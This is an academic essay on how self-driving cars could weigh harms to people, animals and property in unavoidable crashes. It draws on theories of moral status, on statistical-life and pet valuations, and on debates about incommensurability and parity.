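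The third premise seems to be the crux. For some purposes, having more of a feature makes no difference once one has enough. Citizens can vote once they are old enough, and nobody gets a second vote for being older or knowing more about politics. A defender of equal status can say that sentience works the same way, so any being that can suffer counts fully. Kagan allows for this, since the premise is only about what we should expect unless something prevents it. But he thinks anyone who claims that extra capacities make no difference has to explain why.

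In a review of Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Jeff Sebo (2019) sets out another of Kagan's arguments. Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Even a contented mouse probably has much less well-being than most people. If mice and people had the same status, then when we could give the same small benefit to either, we would usually have to choose the mouse. Kagan finds this implausible and infers that a mouse has a weaker claim than a person. Saying that the mouse is doing well for a mouse would avoid this result, but Kagan argues that such adjustments either go wrong when we apply them to people or reintroduce hierarchy.

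Sebo accepts the result about the mouse. He thinks everyone who has moral status has it equally, and that Kagan relies too much on people's reactions to simple imaginary cases. People tend to underestimate what animals can feel and do, and they have an interest in giving animals a low status, because otherwise they would have to change how they live. We cannot solve this by raising our estimates of animals' status, because the same biases affect our sense of how far to raise them.

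This is a serious problem for the argument about mice. It is less of a problem for the numbered argument, which relies more on a general claim about capacities than on anyone's reaction to a mouse. Kagan calls our treatment of animals a moral horror and thinks animals count for far more than we usually admit, so he would also agree with much of what Sebo says about bias.

### Putting every person on one level

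If moral status rises smoothly with capacities, people differ in status too. Some adults are more intelligent or more self-controlled than others, so there would be a reason, perhaps a tiny one, for a self-driving car to protect the more capable of two pedestrians. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. It does not trouble him much, because the differences between people are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, but he accepts that it will trouble many others.

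Jeff McMahan avoids the problem with two levels of moral status. Roughly, beings with sophisticated self-awareness are on the upper level, and other sentient beings are on the lower one. McMahan describes a common belief that killing one person is as wrong as killing another, whatever their ages, intelligence or circumstances, even though a young victim loses more than an old one. He also describes a two-level view on which killing a person can be wrong even when it would do more good than harm overall, while how we should treat a being on the lower level depends only on the overall balance of good and harm.

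A status weight cannot represent this difference. Under the product rule, a victim who loses twice as much always suffers a harm that is twice as bad. On the two-level view, this is true only for animals, and how much a person loses does not affect how wrong it is to kill her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan allows differences in how much people would lose to matter in deciding whom to save. Designers who followed him would therefore have to decide whether a car that swerves into one person while saving another kills the first or only fails to save her.

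Anyone who draws a line between persons and other animals has to explain why it falls where it does. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) describes how hard this is when the features that supposedly give a being its status, such as sentience and sophisticated thought, come in degrees. A defender of the line has to say how much of these features is enough. Two animals with nearly identical abilities could fall on different sides of the line, and one would get far more protection than the other. Adding more levels of status makes the difference between neighboring levels smaller, but it also adds lines to justify.

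Kagan's own solution is to have a handful of levels, and he defends it on practical grounds. He thinks we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for people as they are, with limited knowledge and limited motivation. If there were twenty levels, people would often put an animal on the wrong one, so he expects the best rules to have about six. Purely as an illustration, he suggests these:

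- persons;
- the animals closest to being persons, such as great apes, dolphins, whales and squid;
- highly intelligent animals, such as dogs, pigs and parrots;
- mid-level animals, such as rabbits, cows and squirrels;
- other birds, fish and reptiles;
- insects and spiders.

On this approach, we would normally assign an animal to a level based on its species or a broader biological group, and make exceptions only for obviously unusual individuals. That would suit a car, whose software may be able to recognise a dog but cannot assess that particular dog's abilities. But Kagan's reason for having so few levels may not apply to machines. He says there could be more levels if we were better at telling animals apart, and software could store a separate weight for every species. A company would then need another reason to stop at six, such as wanting the public to understand the rule.

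### Humans with reduced capacities

If status depends on capacities, what is the status of humans whose capacities are no greater than those of some animals? Newborn babies cannot plan or reason, and some people with very severe cognitive disabilities never will. Suppose the woman at the kerb has such a disability. If her capacities alone set her status weight, the car would be allowed to impose a higher risk on her to save the dog than on a woman without one.

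Almost everyone would find that abhorrent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as common sense that babies and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and that most animals do not. But its survey of the main theories suggests that none fully explains why.

Singer uses such cases to argue for raising the status of animals. He asks whether a researcher who experiments on animals would be willing to use an orphaned human infant instead. If not, Singer thinks the researcher is simply favouring his own species, because adult apes, cats and mice are more aware of what is happening to them than an infant is and, as far as we can tell, at least as sensitive to pain.

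Kagan accepts that humans with very severe impairments have a lower status than other people. But he thinks their status is higher than their present capacities would suggest, because they could have been persons, a feature he calls modal personhood. This would put the woman above an animal with a similar mind, but would not by itself make her the equal of other people.

Others reply that the woman is human and that this is enough. Carl Cohen argued in the 1980s that moral status depends on the kind of being someone is, and that humans are a kind that can make moral choices, even if some individuals cannot. Singer would ask why species matters more than skin colour. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and can then discuss its plans for next summer and write poetry. It would still be a dog, but it seems wrong to treat it like an ordinary dog. A defender of species membership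 can agree and say that either being human or being a person is enough for full status. This gives the right answer about both the woman and the retriever, but it does not explain why being human should matter for someone who lacks the capacities that make the retriever a person.

An appeal to potential works better for babies, since most newborns will grow up to be persons and puppies will not. Singer replies that an egg and a sperm, considered together, have the same potential, and few people think they have a right to life. Joel Feinberg pointed out that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. These replies may go too far, since we sometimes treat people differently because of their potential, as when we give a scholarship to a child who could become a fine musician. But the appeal to potential does not cover the woman at the kerb if her disability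 is permanent.

The most useful reply for designers is that people are bad at judging other people's minds, and wrongly placing someone on a lower level could be terrible for them. Kagan therefore thinks the best rules might put even significantly impaired people on the same level as everyone else, perhaps with exceptions for the most extreme and unmistakable cases. A car's cameras cannot measure anyone's cognitive capacities, and a company that tried to infer them from how people look or move would make many mistakes. On almost any of these views, then, a car should give all human beings the same weight. This does not show whether that weight should be higher than a dog's, or by how much.

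It also doesn't fully explain why designers should give the woman equal protection. The worry about mistakes is mainly about other people, whom a car might misclassify. But most of us think she herself is owed as much protection as anyone else, and would think so even if the cameras never made a mistake.

The argument for degrees has another awkward implication. By the third premise, beings whose minds were as far above ours as ours are above a dog's should count for more than we do. If such a being had a status weight of 10 and a person had a weight of 1, an injury a tenth as bad as death for the being would count for as much as a person's death. Kagan finds this possibility humbling but acceptable, and adds that such beings would still have strong duties towards us. People who accept that they count for more than dogs may be less comfortable with counting for less than these beings. They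 could say that status stops rising at personhood, but they would then have to explain why it stops there.

### Where a number could come from

If Kagan is right that a person counts for more than a dog, designers still need to know how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers who believe in degrees of moral status have not worked out fine-grained accounts of what each degree involves. Kagan mentions values such as 1, 0.9 and 0.8, but only to show that we can easily imagine many levels. He says his book offers at best a sketch of a hierarchical theory.

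A single number may not be able to represent moral status. On some views, a lower status means weaker reasons of the same kind, so the reason not to kill a fish might be weaker than the reason not to kill a dog. On others, it means fewer protections. For example, it might be wrong to cause a chicken pain but not wrong to kill it painlessly. A chicken would then need one weight for pain and another, perhaps zero, for death.

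Deriving weights from capacities would require a ratio scale of agency. No such scale exists, and attempts to estimate welfare ranges from lists of traits show how hard it would be to build one. Kagan also has four grounds of status (capacity for well-being, agency, potential and what a being could have been), and someone would have to decide how to combine them. Even with a perfect measure, it would be a further moral assumption that twenty times the agency means twenty times the weight, rather than twice or a thousand times.

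The other obvious way to set status weights is to work backwards from judgements about cases. If someone thinks that a person's death is exactly as bad as the deaths of a hundred dogs, we can choose weights that give this result. Surveys can collect such judgements, but the weights only summarise what people think, and a designer cannot use them to show that those people are right. Joshua Shepherd, in *Preliminaries*, describes moral status as a placeholder for reasons to treat a being in certain ways and denies that it is an independent factor. If so, we have to know how to treat dogs before we can say what their status is, and we cannot work out that treatment by multiplying by a status weight.

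Equal consideration is the exception, because it gives a ratio of one to one without measuring anyone's capacities. This is an advantage for software developers, but not a reason to think the view is true.

Ranking beings by moral status does not determine how much more one counts than another. In *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, Scheessele (2018) arranges beings in a pyramid with four regions. Each being belongs to the highest region whose threshold it meets, and beings in higher regions have a greater degree of moral status. The table lists his regions and thresholds, along with two sets of weights added here, both of which fit his ranking.

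| Region | Threshold | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Moral agency | 4 | 1,000 |
| Significant to full | Sentience | 3 | 10 |
| Minimal to significant | A good of its own | 2 | 1 |
| Negligible to minimal | None | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the car must either brake, which will certainly kill the dog, or swerve, which has a 5% chance of killing the woman. Suppose also that every death has a severity of 1. With weights A, killing the dog scores 3 and the risk to the woman scores 0.2, so the car should swerve. With weights B, killing the dog scores 10 and the risk to the woman scores 50, so the car should brake. Both sets give moral agents more weight than merely sentient beings, as the pyramid does, so we cannot use the pyramid's ranking to choose between them.

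The pyramid is also coarse. A dog and a mouse are in the same region if both are sentient. A newborn baby would be there too, since it is not a moral agent. A designer who assigned weights by region would therefore again face the problem of humans with reduced capacities.

Scheessele mainly asks whether machines themselves have moral status. He argues that some current and foreseeable machines belong roughly with plants and trees, because they may have a good of their own even if they feel nothing. DeGrazia would deny that such a machine has any status, though he thinks a robot could gain it by becoming sentient. It would be very hard to tell whether one had, because robots share no evolutionary history with us and most would have no nervous system to compare with ours. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, survey other reasons for valuing artificial things for their own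 sake. They also warn that digital beings could be copied until they outnumbered people and won every vote. Their numbers would likewise dominate a rule that adds up harms. For now, when a car runs over a delivery robot, the harm is probably only property damage and a late delivery.

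## Whether people, animals and property can share one scale

If objects have a status weight of zero, the product rule gives both a scratched bumper and a demolished house a score of zero. Designers who want to compare a wrecked parked car with a dead dog therefore have to express people's losses from property damage in the same unit as injuries and deaths.

Some views that Owe and colleagues survey would give certain objects a higher score. A medieval window has no interests, but it might matter because it is beautiful or because people value it for its own sake. Few people value a dented car door this way.

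### Converting damage into a risk of death

Economists usually use money as the common scale. They start from the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. Researchers estimate these amounts from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, or from what people say they would pay for safety devices.

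The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The FAA's injury values are based on the department's figure for 2023, which is $13.2 million.

If a statistical life is worth V and the damage costs D, then the damage is as bad as a risk of death p when p times V equals D:

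p = D / V

For a $20,000 loss, p is 20,000 divided by 14,200,000, or about 1 in 710. By this method, a car should accept $20,000 of damage to avoid a 1 in 500 risk of killing someone, but not to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk.

The same method works for injuries. The department counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, or $42,600, so the $20,000 loss is a little less than half as bad as a minor injury. A 5% risk of a critical injury to the woman at the kerb comes to about $421,000. On these figures, it would be much better to hit the parked car than to swerve towards her.

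The result depends on how complete the list of losses is. If the parked car is an ambulance, and losing it raises a patient's risk of dying by one percentage point, that adds $142,000 to the loss, or seven times the repair bill. Software may be able to recognise an ambulance, but it cannot detect whether a patient is waiting for it, so designers would have to use an average figure for this added loss.

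### Where money is a poor measure

What people will pay to reduce a risk depends on what they can afford. *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, by Trottenberg and Rivkin, explains that the U.S. Department of Transportation updates its figure for changes in both prices and real incomes. The figure has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. Part of the increase is inflation, which raises the price of property too. The rest reflects higher incomes. Although death is no worse a harm than it was in 2012, higher incomes mean that the same property damage now balances a smaller risk of death.

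The difference between countries could be much larger. Suppose people in a poor country pay so little for safety that researchers value a statistical life there at $1 million. The same $20,000 of damage to the door would then equal a 1 in 50 risk of death, so a car would be allowed to take fourteen times the risk with people's lives to prevent it. A company could avoid this by using one figure everywhere, but that figure would no longer reflect what people in each country are willing to pay.

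Income also affects how bad the damage is. A $20,000 loss is a nuisance for an insurance company, but an uninsured cleaner could lose her job because of it. Dividing by V gives both losses the same value, although the product rule is supposed to measure how bad a harm is for its victim.

Agencies also disagree about whether to value everyone's life equally. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites comments on a 2023 draft in which the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US product safety regulator, proposed valuing a child's life at twice the adult figure. The economist W. Kip Viscusi told the commission that its approach had no sound rationale. A car using the doubled figure would treat the $20,000 loss as equal to a 1 in 1,420 risk of a child's death.

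The value of a statistical life applies to small risks spread over many people, and people often behave differently when they know who is in danger. Carlson, Haeder and colleagues (2019) point out in *Monetizing Bowser* that someone may spend only a limited amount to make a house safer for a grandmother, yet spend everything to keep her alive after a fall. The woman at the kerb is identifiable by the time the car is about to hit her, but the designers had chosen the rule when she was still one of millions of possible victims, so the statistical figure seems reasonable for their purposes.

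Irreplaceable objects are harder to value. The cost of repair is a good measure of the harm when a repair leaves the owner roughly where she was before. Suppose that a box on the back seat of the parked car holds the only photographs of the owner's dead son. Their market price is close to zero. The amount she would pay to protect them depends on her savings, and she may refuse any sum offered for them.

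The photographs may be irreplaceable and still be comparable with other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports the philosopher James Griffin's warning that people can mistake irreplaceability for incommensurability. Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla over one scoop of chocolate may miss the taste of chocolate without doubting her choice. Similarly, the owner of the photographs would give them up at once to save her daughter's life, even though nothing could replace them.

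### The price of a dog

Carlson and colleagues tried to price a dog's life in the same way as a person's by surveying 4,682 Americans who kept dogs mainly as pets. They asked each owner to imagine a new strain of canine flu that would give the dog a 12% chance of dying in the coming year. A vaccine would cut the risk to 2%, and the researchers offered it at a random price between $5 and $3,000. To guard against people saying yes too easily, they counted an acceptance only if the owner rated their certainty at least 8 out of 10.

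On average, dog owners would pay an estimated $676 to reduce their dog's risk of death by ten percentage points. Dividing by 0.10 gives $6,760 per statistical dog life. Carlson and colleagues recommend $10,000, partly because owners who found the scenario believable were willing to pay more. They describe this as a first estimate and a very round number. Weimer and Vining (2024), in *You Bet Your (Dog's) Life*, think such a figure is useful for judging regulations that affect dogs' risk of death.

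Owners' willingness to pay did not fall in proportion to the reduction in risk. When the vaccine reduced the risk by only six points, they should have been willing to pay about 60% as much, or $406, but they were willing to pay $603. The value of a dog's life is therefore about $10,000 when calculated from the weaker vaccine and under $7,000 when calculated from the stronger one. Carlson and colleagues see the lower payment for the weaker vaccine as a sign that people understood the question. That is a fair reading, but we cannot learn much about the value of a dog's life from a payment that barely changes with the risk.

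The survey found no measurable effect of income on the dog's price. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that this raises some concern about whether people treated the question as a real economic choice, since richer people normally buy more of what they want. The result therefore may not show that the dog's price avoids the human figure's problem of depending on income.

A larger problem is that the survey measures what owners would pay and not what the dogs would, as Carlson and colleagues acknowledge. In one version, the flu caused choking and severe pain before death instead of killing suddenly. Owners would pay $715 to reduce this risk, only $39 more than for sudden death, and that difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. A dog's suffering affects the figure only if it has an owner who cares about the suffering and can imagine it, so a stray's suffering is left out.

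Carlson and colleagues reply that the same objection applies to values for children, which also rely on what adults will pay. But nobody thinks an orphan's life is worthless because there is no parent to pay for it. We use what parents will pay as evidence of how much a child's safety matters, and we would ignore it if it gave an absurd answer. What owners will pay can be similar evidence about dogs, but it leaves out the dog's own interest unless owners happen to represent it well.

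The omission changes what the car should do. The table compares the survey's figure with two estimates of absolute severity for a dog with seven years to live, each with a status weight of 1.

| Basis for scoring the dog's death | Share of a human death | Equivalent in money |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare range estimated for pigs | 1/12 | $1.2 million |
| Welfare range from neuron counts | 1/180 | $79,000 |
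| Owners' willingness to pay | 1/1,420 | $10,000 |

If hitting the parked car costs $20,000, a self-driving car that values the dog at the owners' price should kill the dog. If it uses either of the other figures, it should hit the parked car. A status weight of 0.1 lowers the neuron figure to $7,900, so a car using that figure should then kill the dog too.

The best use of the survey may be to add the owner's $10,000 to the dog's own loss, since the dog's death harms both. Even so, this may count part of the dog's loss twice, because some owners would buy the vaccine for the dog's sake.

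### Whether some things have no exchange rate

These problems might only mean that we need better estimates, but some philosophers think there is nothing to estimate. Joseph Raz calls two things incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. He thinks some things cannot be compared, which is a stronger claim than that they lack a shared unit.

Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would feel insulted. He thinks this is partly because being someone's companion involves refusing to put a price on the relationship. Many owners would react similarly if a stranger offered to buy their dog.

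However, Raz does not conclude that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who chose money would be acting against reason, and he denies this. So his argument does not support a rule that protects pets no matter what else is harmed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ruth Chang objects that his account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Her objection matters for cars because the designer is not the dog's companion, and a stray may have no companion at all.

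Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, argues that some comparisons, such as ranking every work of art by beauty, have no point. She thinks if a comparison serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which thing is better. Chang replies that we sometimes need to compare such things. An unavoidable crash is an example, since the car will hit something whether or not anyone has made the comparison.

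### The small-improvement argument

A more formal argument avoids any appeal to insult or social convention. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits it to Ronald de Sousa and considers it the strongest existing argument for incomparability. Suppose a car must either kill a stray dog or smash a 300-year-old wooden statue beside a village street. If it swerves into the statue, it will also break a $50 lantern. The argument then goes like this, with "better" meaning less bad overall:

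1. Smashing the statue and the lantern is neither better nor worse than killing the dog.
2. Smashing only the statue is better than smashing the statue and the lantern.
3. Smashing only the statue is not better than killing the dog.
4. So smashing the statue and the lantern is neither better nor worse than killing the dog, and the two are not equally bad either.

The conclusion follows because, when two options are equally bad, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. If these two options were equally bad, sparing the lantern would make swerving better than killing the dog, which contradicts the third premise.

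The second premise is hard to deny, since it is only the claim that a broken lantern is a loss. The third is also plausible, because a $50 difference would probably not help someone who cannot choose between a dog's life and a village's statue.

The first premise is easier to attack, because perhaps one option is worse and we can't tell which. Chang replies with the example of choosing between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You can taste both and judge that neither is better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't be better than the coffee. You are the authority on which one tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of.

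That reply doesn't cover the dog and the statue, whose value isn't a matter of anyone's taste. For such cases, Chang describes a committee comparing two philosophers for a job. After reading everything and consulting widely, its members conclude that neither has shown more talent. She thinks their careful work is positive evidence that neither is better, and that a sceptic has to explain why people so often reach this conclusion by mistake. A panel of villagers, historians and vets could study the statue and the dog just as carefully, but they would have far less evidence, since nobody knows how good the dog's remaining years would be for it. If the panel could not decide, ignorance would be a more natural explanation than it is for Chang's committee.

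Chang also has a version that does not depend on a judgement about any particular case. It starts with a swerve that would break only a flowerpot and adds damage one dollar at a time until the swerve would destroy a cathedral. Most people would say the car should swerve at the start and hit the dog at the end. It seems a single dollar cannot turn swerving from the better option into the worse one, so there must be some amount of damage at which swerving is neither better nor worse. The options cannot be equally bad at that amount, because then fifty cents less damage would make swerving better and fifty cents more would make it worse, and a single dollar would have made the difference after all.

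Anyone who thinks an animal's life outranks any amount of property would reject the starting point, because on their view the cathedral never outweighs the dog. The argument also resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Chang denies that her argument is of this kind.

### Parity or vagueness

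Most philosophers who accept the argument conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks this conclusion is premature, because there may be a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par, besides better, worse and equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their gifts are too different to be exactly equal, but it would be odd to say we cannot compare them at all.

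To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She thinks that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the line, such a small difference cannot make him incomparable with the next, so he is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo. We could similarly imagine a line of less and less valuable statues that starts with the 300-year-old statue and ends with a plastic garden gnome. Killing the dog is clearly worse than smashing the gnome, so by the same reasoning we can compare the dog's death with the loss of the 300-year-old statue.

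Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with", just as the paradox of the heap exploits the vagueness of "heap". This seems a strong objection, since the trouble in both comes from small steps that each look harmless.

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, thinks vagueness explains the hard cases themselves. He considers a government that could preserve a rainforest or open it up for commercial use. If the economic benefits are enormous, opening it up is better, and if they are tiny, preserving it is better. In between, there may be a zone where the comparison has no definite answer. Applied to the dog and an increasing amount of property damage, his argument runs roughly as follows:

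1. Suppose Raz is right about the middle zone, so that it is false there that the damage is worse and false that the dog's death is worse.
2. If the upper edge of the zone is blurred, then for some amounts of damage it is false that the dog's death is worse, but not quite false that the damage is worse.
3. For those amounts, the damage has a clear advantage in badness, so it is worse. They therefore lie above the zone, and the edge is not blurred after all.
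4. So there is an exact dollar at which "the damage is worse" changes from true to false.
5. Nobody could detect such a boundary, and it is implausible that one exists.

Broome concludes that in the middle zone it is neither true nor false that the damage is worse. The comparison is vague, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald.

The third step relies on what Broome calls the collapsing principle. He defends it with an example in which Canberra's next suburb will be named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose the candidates are Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater than Exe, but not quite false that Exe is greater than Wye, then Exe should obviously get the suburb. Broome thinks this could not be obvious unless Exe really were greater. That doesn't follow, because it might be right to give Exe the suburb for having the better claim to it, even if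 it is not quite true that Exe is greater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle. Broome also admits that his own view leaves a fairly sharp boundary between amounts for which "the damage is worse" is true and amounts for which it is not true, but he considers this the lesser evil.

The small-improvement argument cannot settle the dispute on its own. Nicolas Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from a kind of indeterminacy that vague words can produce. Vagueness seems the simpler explanation for the dog and the statue. Words like "worse" are surely vague to some extent, and nobody has fixed exactly how much weight heritage has against an animal's life.

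If Broome is right, a common scale is possible but inexact. He describes a method from the economist Amartya Sen that designers could adapt. They would use a range of reasonable weights instead of a single one, and treat one option as better only if it is better on every weight in the range. Suppose they accept any value from $79,000 to $1.2 million for the dog's death. The car should then hit the parked car if the damage would be $20,000, and kill the dog if the damage would be $5 million. If the statue is worth $300,000, the method gives no answer, because that amount falls within the range.

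Designers who use such a range in effect side with Broome. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that intervals of value cannot represent options that are on a par.

### Refusing to make the comparison

Many people refuse to discuss an exchange rate between lives and money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied this refusal in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They call it a "taboo trade-off" when someone weighs a thing people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In a "tragic trade-off", both things are sacred.

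In one of their experiments, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs. Others read about an administrator who had one liver for two dying boys. The researchers also varied whether the administrator decided quickly or after long thought. People thought better of him if he took a long time to choose between the two boys, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny in the end.

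People's condemnation of the administrator does not necessarily show that lives and money have no common scale. They might condemn the administrator because they think the right answer is obvious, which would require a comparison. They might also think that a decent person would not consider the question, whatever the answer is.

Tetlock's later work also suggests that the refusal is less firm than it looks. *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic, for example by pointing out that the hospital's million dollars might buy equipment that saves other children. People also take small risks to save money all the time, as when they buy an older car with fewer airbags.

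Someone can buy the cheaper car without having any view about what a life is worth, so such purchases don't show that everyone has a hidden exchange rate. The dog survey also shows how much a price can change with the question. Tetlock's results are better evidence about how the public would react to a car company than about whether a common scale exists. A company that published a price for a child's life might cause outrage even if its cars were safer as a result.

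The hospital experiment also involved a child, and people may feel differently about animals. The owners in the dog survey answered questions about paying to reduce their pets' risk of death, and many people decline expensive treatment at the vet. But some seem to treat a pet's life as nearly priceless. Carlson and colleagues mention a study in which 10 of 190 people said they would pay more than $100,000 for surgery to save a dog.

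### Acting when neither option is worse

A car must act even when it ranks neither option as worse. Sen distinguishes between choosing an option that is at least as good as every other and choosing one that is not worse than any other. In the case of the dog and the statue, neither option meets the first standard and both meet the second, so designers need a further rule to choose between them. The German ethics commission's rule that cars should accept harm to animals or property to prevent injury to people does not help, because it does not rank animals against property.

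Designers could set a default, such as braking in the lane whenever the comparison doesn't settle which harm is worse. Other drivers can predict this and engineers can test it. But the default would harm the same kind of victim every time. Every car running the software would kill the animal in the road and spare the statue beside it, so the designers would have put property ahead of animals in all the undecided cases without giving a reason.

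The car could instead choose at random. Broome suggests that tossing a coin may be appropriate when neither candidate for a prize is greater than the other, and a random choice would spread the losses. But the company could not tell the dog's owner why her dog died when another car had spared one in the same situation. Random choices can also cause avoidable losses. Suppose two cars must each either kill a dog or swerve and break a statue, and only the first would also break a lantern by swerving. If the first car swerves and the second kills the dog, the total loss is one dog, one statue and one lantern. If each had done the opposite, a dog and a statue would still have been lost, but the lantern would have survived.

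A similar problem arises for someone choosing between two incommensurable careers. She might swap back and forth, accepting a slightly worse version each time, and end up much worse off than when she started. Broome says she should stick to her earlier choice unless she is willing to disown it. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can commit to one, and that the commitment itself gives us a reason to stay with it. Either answer suggests that a company should settle such cases once for its whole fleet.

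The car could break ties with a second criterion, such as preferring the damage that people can most easily repair. It would then hit a parked car rather than a dog, though this would not help much with the old statue. The designers have no good reason to use this criterion unless it matters morally whether a loss is permanent, and in that case the original comparison should already have included permanence, so the tie-breaker counts it twice. The wider the range of weights they started with, the more cases the tie-breaker would decide.

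Alternatively, the company could pick a single exchange rate from within the reasonable range, say $150,000 of damage for a dog's death, and apply it everywhere. Two cars using this rate would never waste the lantern. A fixed rate also helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare about options that are on a par. Suppose a car has two manoeuvres available and a dog is equally likely to run left or right. If the dog runs left, the first manoeuvre kills it and the second smashes the statue. If it runs right, the reverse happens. The first manoeuvre also spares the lantern either way. It seems better, since both manoeuvres have the same chances of killing the dog and smashing the statue. Yet whichever way the dog runs, the first manoeuvre's outcome is not better than the second's, because the lantern matters too little to decide between a dog and a statue. Hare thinks we should take the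 sure gain, but philosophers still disagree about this. With a fixed exchange rate, the first manoeuvre scores $50 better.

The drawback is that the company would have chosen the $150,000 rate rather than discovered it. If a car smashed a village's $140,000 statue to save a dog, the villagers could point out that a rate of $130,000 was just as reasonable and would have saved the statue. The company could defend having a fixed rate, but it would have no argument for setting it at $150,000.

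## Multiplying moral status by harm severity

The product rule scores an option by adding up the harms it risks, each multiplied by its probability and by the victim's status weight:

badness = Σ (probability × status weight × severity)

The symbol Σ means we add the results for all the victims. Suppose a swerve carries a 5% risk of injuring a woman and a 50% risk of killing a dog. The woman has a status weight of 1 and the dog has a weight of 0.02. Her injury has a severity of 0.3 and the dog's death has a severity of 1. The risk to the woman scores 0.05 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.015, and the risk to the dog scores 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.01. The swerve's total score is 0.025, and the car should prefer any option with a lower total.

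Multiplying probability by severity is common practice. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* cites a definition of risk as the product of collision probability and estimated harm. Adding status weights is controversial. Designers can leave them out if every victim is a person and all people count equally, as in the procedure by Evans and colleagues, which scores only harm to people. They need something like a status weight when an animal, such as a dog, could also be harmed.

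### The shortest argument for multiplying

Even if status and severity both matter, multiplying them needs a justification. Adding them clearly fails, since a person with a status of 10 who suffers no harm would still add 10 to the total. A more serious alternative is a table with a separate score for every combination of victim and injury. For five kinds of victim and six levels of injury, designers would have to justify thirty numbers, whereas the product rule needs only eleven, five for status and six for severity.

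The product rule's simplicity does not make it correct. Decision theory offers a better argument for it, and *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, is the standard source for arguments of this form. Let B(victim, harm) stand for how bad it is that a given kind of victim suffers a given harm.

1. When a harm is uncertain, its badness is B multiplied by its probability. If several harms are possible, we add up the results.
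2. Trade-offs between risks of different severities are the same for every kind of victim. For example, if a 30% risk of death is exactly as bad as a certain broken pelvis for a person, it is for a dog too.
3. Two scales that rank every possible gamble in the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So B(dog, harm) = a + b × B(person, harm), where a and b are fixed numbers and b is positive.
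4. Suffering no harm is equally neutral for everyone, so it scores 0 for both the dog and the person. This means that a is 0.
5. So B(dog, harm) = b × B(person, harm).

The person's score for each harm is now the severity factor, and b is the dog's status weight when a person's weight is 1. Keeney and Raiffa call the assumption in step 2 utility independence.

Designers cannot use the argument to work out how large b should be. The argument also does not show that b measures moral status, because a person who disliked dogs could satisfy all the premises and have a very low b. There is a similar difficulty in research ethics, where *Articulating the need to minimize moral incursions in research* warns that any approach to minimising moral wrongs assumes broad agreement about matters such as moral status, and that people may not agree.

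Some people would reject step 4, although it looks trivial. Suppose a car swerves towards a pedestrian to save a dog and misses her by a few centimetres. She is unhurt and never notices. If the car wronged her by risking her safety, but would not have wronged a dog in her place, then "no harm" is not equally neutral for both. Designers could answer that this wrong belongs under a separate rule about imposing risks, so that the product rule covers only harm.

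### Whether death and pain trade off alike for dogs and people

Step 2 is much easier to attack. Many people think death outweighs pain by more for a human being than for an animal. Suppose a designer, Ana, holds the following views about how bad these harms are:

| Victim | Broken leg | Death | Death compared with broken leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.01 | 1 | 100 times as bad |
| Dog | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 times as bad |

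If each harm to a dog gets the same severity score as the same harm to a person, no single status weight for dogs fits Ana's views. Her views on broken legs imply a weight of 0.5, and her views on deaths imply 0.05. If she programs the car with 0.5, it will accept up to a 50% risk of killing a person to save a dog, but she thinks the limit should be 5%. If she uses 0.05, the car will break as many as twenty dogs' legs to spare one person's leg, but she thinks it should break no more than two.

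Rules for animal research provide some evidence that institutions treat death and pain differently for animals. Committees weigh harms against benefits before approving an experiment, and *How ignoring the harm of killing undermines the ethical legitimacy of animal research* (2026) concludes that they systematically overlook killing as a harm, even under Swiss rules, which are among the strictest in the world. No committee would overlook the death of a human volunteer, so if these rules are right, step 2 is false.

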